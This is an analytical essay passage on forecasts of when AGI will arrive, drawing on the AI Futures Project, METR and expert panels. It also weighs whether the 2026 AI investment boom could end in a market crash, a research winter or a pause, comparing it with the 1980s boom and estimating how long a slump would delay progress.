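The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI is developed. Its experts answered in April and May, before the events that led others to change their predicted dates.

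Some prominent forecasts cannot go in the table because they don't define what they predict. The last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how anyone will score it. Benaich does grade his old predictions. He counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

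The Metaculus date for weakly general AI shows how unstable even a well-defined forecast can be. In December 2024 the median was December 2026. In June 2026 it was June 2028, still about two years away. Over the next four months it moved more than nine months closer.

The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates in both directions. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. One of its methods starts with how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that the milestone would come at about 20 times normal speed. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and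 puts the milestone in the spring of 2028.

Changing the first estimate moves the date less than one might expect. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the same calculation gives the spring of 2029. Doubling every ten months instead of five would delay the date by almost two years. Much of the evidence for rapid doubling comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

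The group then brought its dates forward because of a report from METR, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November.

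This evidence is important but hard for outsiders to assess. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research found that AI performs far better on such tasks than on others.

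Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Most of the forecasts were for 2027, and one was for mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods rely heavily on recent data from one company. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

### How much of the disagreement comes from history

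None of these groups reports how much weight its members gave to the failures of the past 70 years, but a rough comparison with Laplace's rule gives some idea. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039. Together these imply a 20 per cent chance by 2039. This is close to the 15 per cent given by Laplace's rule, which considers only how long AI research has gone on without producing AGI, although the experts may have reached their forecast in a different way.

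Laplace's rule gives 1.4 per cent for 2027, while the middle of the AI Futures Project's range for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 is 50 per cent. Moving from 1.4 to 50 per cent would require recent evidence that is about 71 times as likely if such AI is coming in 2027 as if it is not. With Davidson's central starting point of 1 in 300, the same evidence would give 16 per cent.

The choice of base rate matters a great deal, but how one interprets recent evidence matters more. Someone who ignored that evidence would estimate 1.4 per cent or less.

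People who answer the same question also disagree a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median of 2050 therefore summarizes the forecasts of many unsure people who disagree about the date.

A forecaster's own recent errors may be more useful than Simon's. Lifland's earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman programmer, but he forecast 2030 because he suspected the model had left something out. In August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He again chose a later date than his new model gave, but adjusted it by less because he trusted the new model more.

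The end of 2027 will be a much better test of the AI Futures Project's methods than of Laplace's rule. If development continues at full speed and no superhuman AI researcher has appeared by then, there will be good reason to trust the group's methods less, but the rule's estimate for the following ten years will fall only from 12.3 to 12.2 per cent.

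## Whether the present boom could end in another winter

Many people who forecast AGI within a few years extend trends that depend on companies buying more computing power every year. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total of the companies' plans for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

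Some of this money is not for AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the quarter. But commercial investment in AI in 1985 was about $3 billion at today's prices, so these four companies are probably spending more than 100 times as much on AI as the whole industry did then.

### The two booms compared

Most of the 2026 entries in the table come from Fitzgerald, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) and the *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The figure for Amazon's cloud revenue comes from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. The figure on profits comes from *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

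| | 1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies, about $1 billion in 1985; the US government, $157 million | Companies, four of which plan to spend $720–740 billion this year |
| How concentrated the money is | Many startups and company AI groups; one main funder of American research, DARPA | AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies |
| Revenue | A few million dollars in 1980, billions in 1988 | $46 billion in one quarter for Amazon's cloud business alone, though not all from AI |
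| Special hardware | Lisp machines, until ordinary workstations overtook them | AI chips, which can run many kinds of model but suit little other work |
| Upkeep | Specialists who revised each customer's rules | Electricity, and new servers about every six years |
| Measured usefulness | Companies' own estimates, such as $40 million a year at Digital | Time savings of 20–50% on some tasks; 37% of companies report any effect on profit |
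| Technical progress | Good in speech recognition; expert systems stayed narrow | The software tasks AI can complete grew from seconds of human work in 2020 to 16 hours |

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls the boom of the 1980s a "government-funded AI bubble". The phrase describes the Japanese and DARPA projects better than the expert-system companies. When those companies' sales began to fall, government money partly protected researchers. Today the companies that sell AI also pay for much of the research, so a fall in sales would probably affect researchers sooner.

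Suppliers now do the upkeep that customers once did, since an AI company can improve a model once for all its customers. But suppliers have to keep replacing hardware. Google put about 65 per cent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If all four companies divided $740 billion the same way, the equipment they bought in 2026 would lose about $80 billion in value every year until it wore out.

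The evidence that AI is useful is better than it was in the 1980s, but still mixed. In McKinsey's survey, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents on a large scale, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profit had not risen. The BIS notes that estimates of productivity gains for whole economies are usually below 1 per cent over a long period, far less than the savings on single tasks. Companies may need more time to reorganise their work, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but lenders and shareholders may not wait that long.

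### The case for a bust

The four companies used to pay for their data centres easily with cash from businesses such as advertising and online shopping. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they spent on property and equipment. In the same months of 2026, the surplus was only $1.3 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish investment site. For the latest quarter, PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, which also counts Oracle, calculates that the five companies together spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, with only Microsoft covering its own spending.

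Borrowing fills much of the gap. Companies issued about $450 billion of AI debt between January and the beginning of October 2026, according to a Bank of England figure in Dina (2026), *‘Not everybody always wins’*. The same five companies owed only 3 per cent of outstanding dollar bonds with good credit ratings at the end of 2025, but they accounted for more than 15 per cent of those issued in 2026 up to early May. Most AI debt runs for more than ten years. It has mainly paid for buildings, not chips, but the Bank of England points out that a data centre can quickly become outdated if it can't support the latest chips.

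The AI industry's revenue would have to grow enormously to pay for its infrastructure. The consultancy Bain estimates that the industry will need $6 trillion a year by 2031 to finance what is required to meet expected demand, according to the Russian news site ServerNews. That is more than 30 times what Amazon's cloud business earns in a year at its present rate.

Suppliers also finance their customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory and the laboratory spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. If the laboratory fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. Finance.ua reports that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

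Sensible companies can still collectively spend too much. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models the boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. A company that builds another data centre attracts some new business and takes some from its rivals. Both benefit the company, but moving customers between suppliers adds little for society, so every company has a reason to build more than is socially worthwhile. Based on company accounts and disclosed deals, the model's estimate of investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if lower prices would attract few extra customers.

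If revenue disappoints, indebted companies have to sell chips and data centres at the same time. The most likely buyers are other AI companies, which are also short of money, so prices drop and everyone's losses grow. In the model, busts are deeper after larger booms.

These results depend on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the revenue, and it is too early to know if they will. Under the model, AI still merits substantial investment. If investment is 1.5 times the efficient level, the efficient level for the four companies in 2026 would be two-thirds of their planned spending, or roughly $490 billion, which is more than they spent in 2025. In a bust, though, investment could fall well below the efficient level before it recovered.

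Shortages of electricity, workers and chips could delay the revenue that lenders are counting on. Microsoft has already lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. However, shortages also make a glut less likely and keep older chips in demand.

Shareholders are already uneasy. The big technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by 13 per cent. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the largest data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS.

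Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have been warning about the boom for more than a year. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements compared it with the booms in canals, railways and the internet, which ended in falling investment and recessions (Axios, *The AI boom's historical warning*, 2026). In October IMF head Kristalina Georgieva warned that disappointing revenue at AI developers could lower the value of technology companies (IANS, *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil*). In November Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey named delayed profits and weakening public trust as risks to financial stability (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*).

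Central banks have to plan for bad outcomes even when they think them unlikely, so these warnings are not forecasts. The Bank of England has modelled how the financial system would cope with a 45 per cent fall in American share prices, which would lower British GDP by 2.2 percentage points, and concluded that British banks could withstand it. The warnings are also little guide to when a fall might come. In October 2025 the IMF said that the risk from relying on a few large companies was already higher than in the dot-com bubble, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). A year later the four companies were investing 84 per cent more, and the IMF still did not predict an imminent collapse.

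### The case against a bust

Demand is growing quickly too. Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39 per cent in the year to the third quarter, and the company thinks this growth can exceed 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong cloud growth at Google and Microsoft as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew even faster from a smaller base, and their combined annualised revenue reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025.

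The laboratories' revenue figures are less reliable than Amazon's. They are unaudited, and an annualised figure extrapolates a year's sales from a short period, often a month. Amazon and the other listed companies also publish unaudited quarterly results, but accountants review these and later audit the annual accounts. Cloud revenue is an imperfect measure of demand for AI for a different reason: it includes revenue from ordinary computing and from laboratories in which the cloud companies have invested.

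Large customers say they will keep buying. Between May and July, PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73 per cent expected to increase it over the next year, although many thought the benefits would take years to arrive. Such plans can change. Many of the large companies that were enthusiastic about AI in 1984 closed their AI groups within a few years.

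The biggest spenders on AI are financially much stronger than the startups of the 1980s. Most have low debt and high credit ratings, and they could stop building data centres without going out of business, whereas Teknowledge had little to sell except expert systems. A wave of bankruptcies among them is therefore unlikely, but their strength offers less protection to AI research. Because they don't depend on AI, they could cut spending on it quickly, which would endanger the laboratories that rely on them for money and computing power.

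Technical progress is probably the most important difference from the 1980s. Expert systems stayed narrow, whereas the length of software task AI can complete has doubled about every four months since 2023, according to METR's estimate. A customer who found AI disappointing in 2025 could try a much more capable system a year later. The four companies still nearly doubled their investment in the year after GPT-5's poor reception in August 2025.

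Better AI does not guarantee profits, however. Competition may force suppliers to lower their prices until most of the benefit goes to customers. According to ServerNews, the investment bank Jefferies has warned of "massive capital destruction" in the United States and sees cheap open models from China as an additional threat. Google admits that its AI answers and Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. A fall in share prices or in spending on data centres is therefore easier to imagine than a failure of the technology.

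### Market crash, research winter, pause and loss of political interest

A market crash, in which AI companies fall sharply in value and investors stop putting in money, can happen even if the technology works. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* that the canal, railway and dot-com booms all started with real breakthroughs that attracted more capital than they could repay. People kept using railways and the internet after the crashes.

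A crash could cause a research winter, since the companies that would lose money also pay for much of the research. Companies could also cause a smaller research slump while sales were still growing, if they decided existing models were good enough and moved their researchers to products.

Wilson thinks Hendler's explanations for the winter of the 1980s are too subjective for anyone to say firmly whether the same conditions exist now. One of those conditions, cheap hardware, seems to have partly reversed, since training the most capable models has become so expensive that few organisations can afford it.

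A deliberate pause is different because developers or governments stop the training of larger models while money is still available. In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down, but less than seven weeks later Amazon and Google were still planning to spend considerably more in 2027. Companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause, but a long one could still cause a crash because investors have paid for many of the chips in the hope of better models.

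Political interest can fall while investment rises. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American government turned away from AI safety although the boom was still accelerating. A crash might lead politicians to give AI more attention, for example if it threatened pensions or companies asked for bailouts. They would probably focus on banks and jobs, and expectations of AGI might influence them less.

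### How long a slump would delay progress

Developers have improved AI partly by using more computing power to train each new generation of models. Suppose, for illustration, that some level of capability requires 1,000 times as much training computing power as today's largest models. If the amount used grows by a factor of *g* each year, reaching that level would take log 1,000 / log *g* years. At 5 times a year, it would take 4.3 years. If a slump permanently reduced growth to 1.5 times a year, it would take 17 years.

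A short slump matters much less. One year of growth at the slower rate achieves about as much as three months at the faster rate, so each year of the slump delays the goal by about nine months. Two years of slow growth followed by a full recovery would postpone it by only a year and a half.

The calculation leaves out better algorithms, which let developers get the same result with less compute. The table adds an invented rate of improvement in algorithms.

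| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from better algorithms | Years to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | None | 4.3 |
| 1.5 times | None | 17.0 |
| 1.5 times for two years, then 5 times | None | 5.8 |
| 5 times | 3 times | 2.6 |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.6 |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 8.5 |

If algorithms kept improving by a factor of three a year, even a permanent slowdown in the growth of compute would delay the goal by only two years. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and a company in a slump may also lay off some of its researchers. If algorithmic improvement also slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, the delay would be about six years.

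AI-assisted research could shorten the delay further. If AI systems take over more of the work of designing and testing their successors, a laboratory could make progress with fewer people, though it would still need chips to run experiments. No one knows whether 1,000 times more compute would be enough for AGI, or whether AGI needs that much.

A fall in spending would not reduce training compute proportionally. A company that buys fewer chips than last year still adds to its stock until the old ones wear out, and it can move chips from serving customers to training. After a crash, bankrupt companies might have to sell their chips cheaply, so a laboratory with money left could buy more compute than it had planned.
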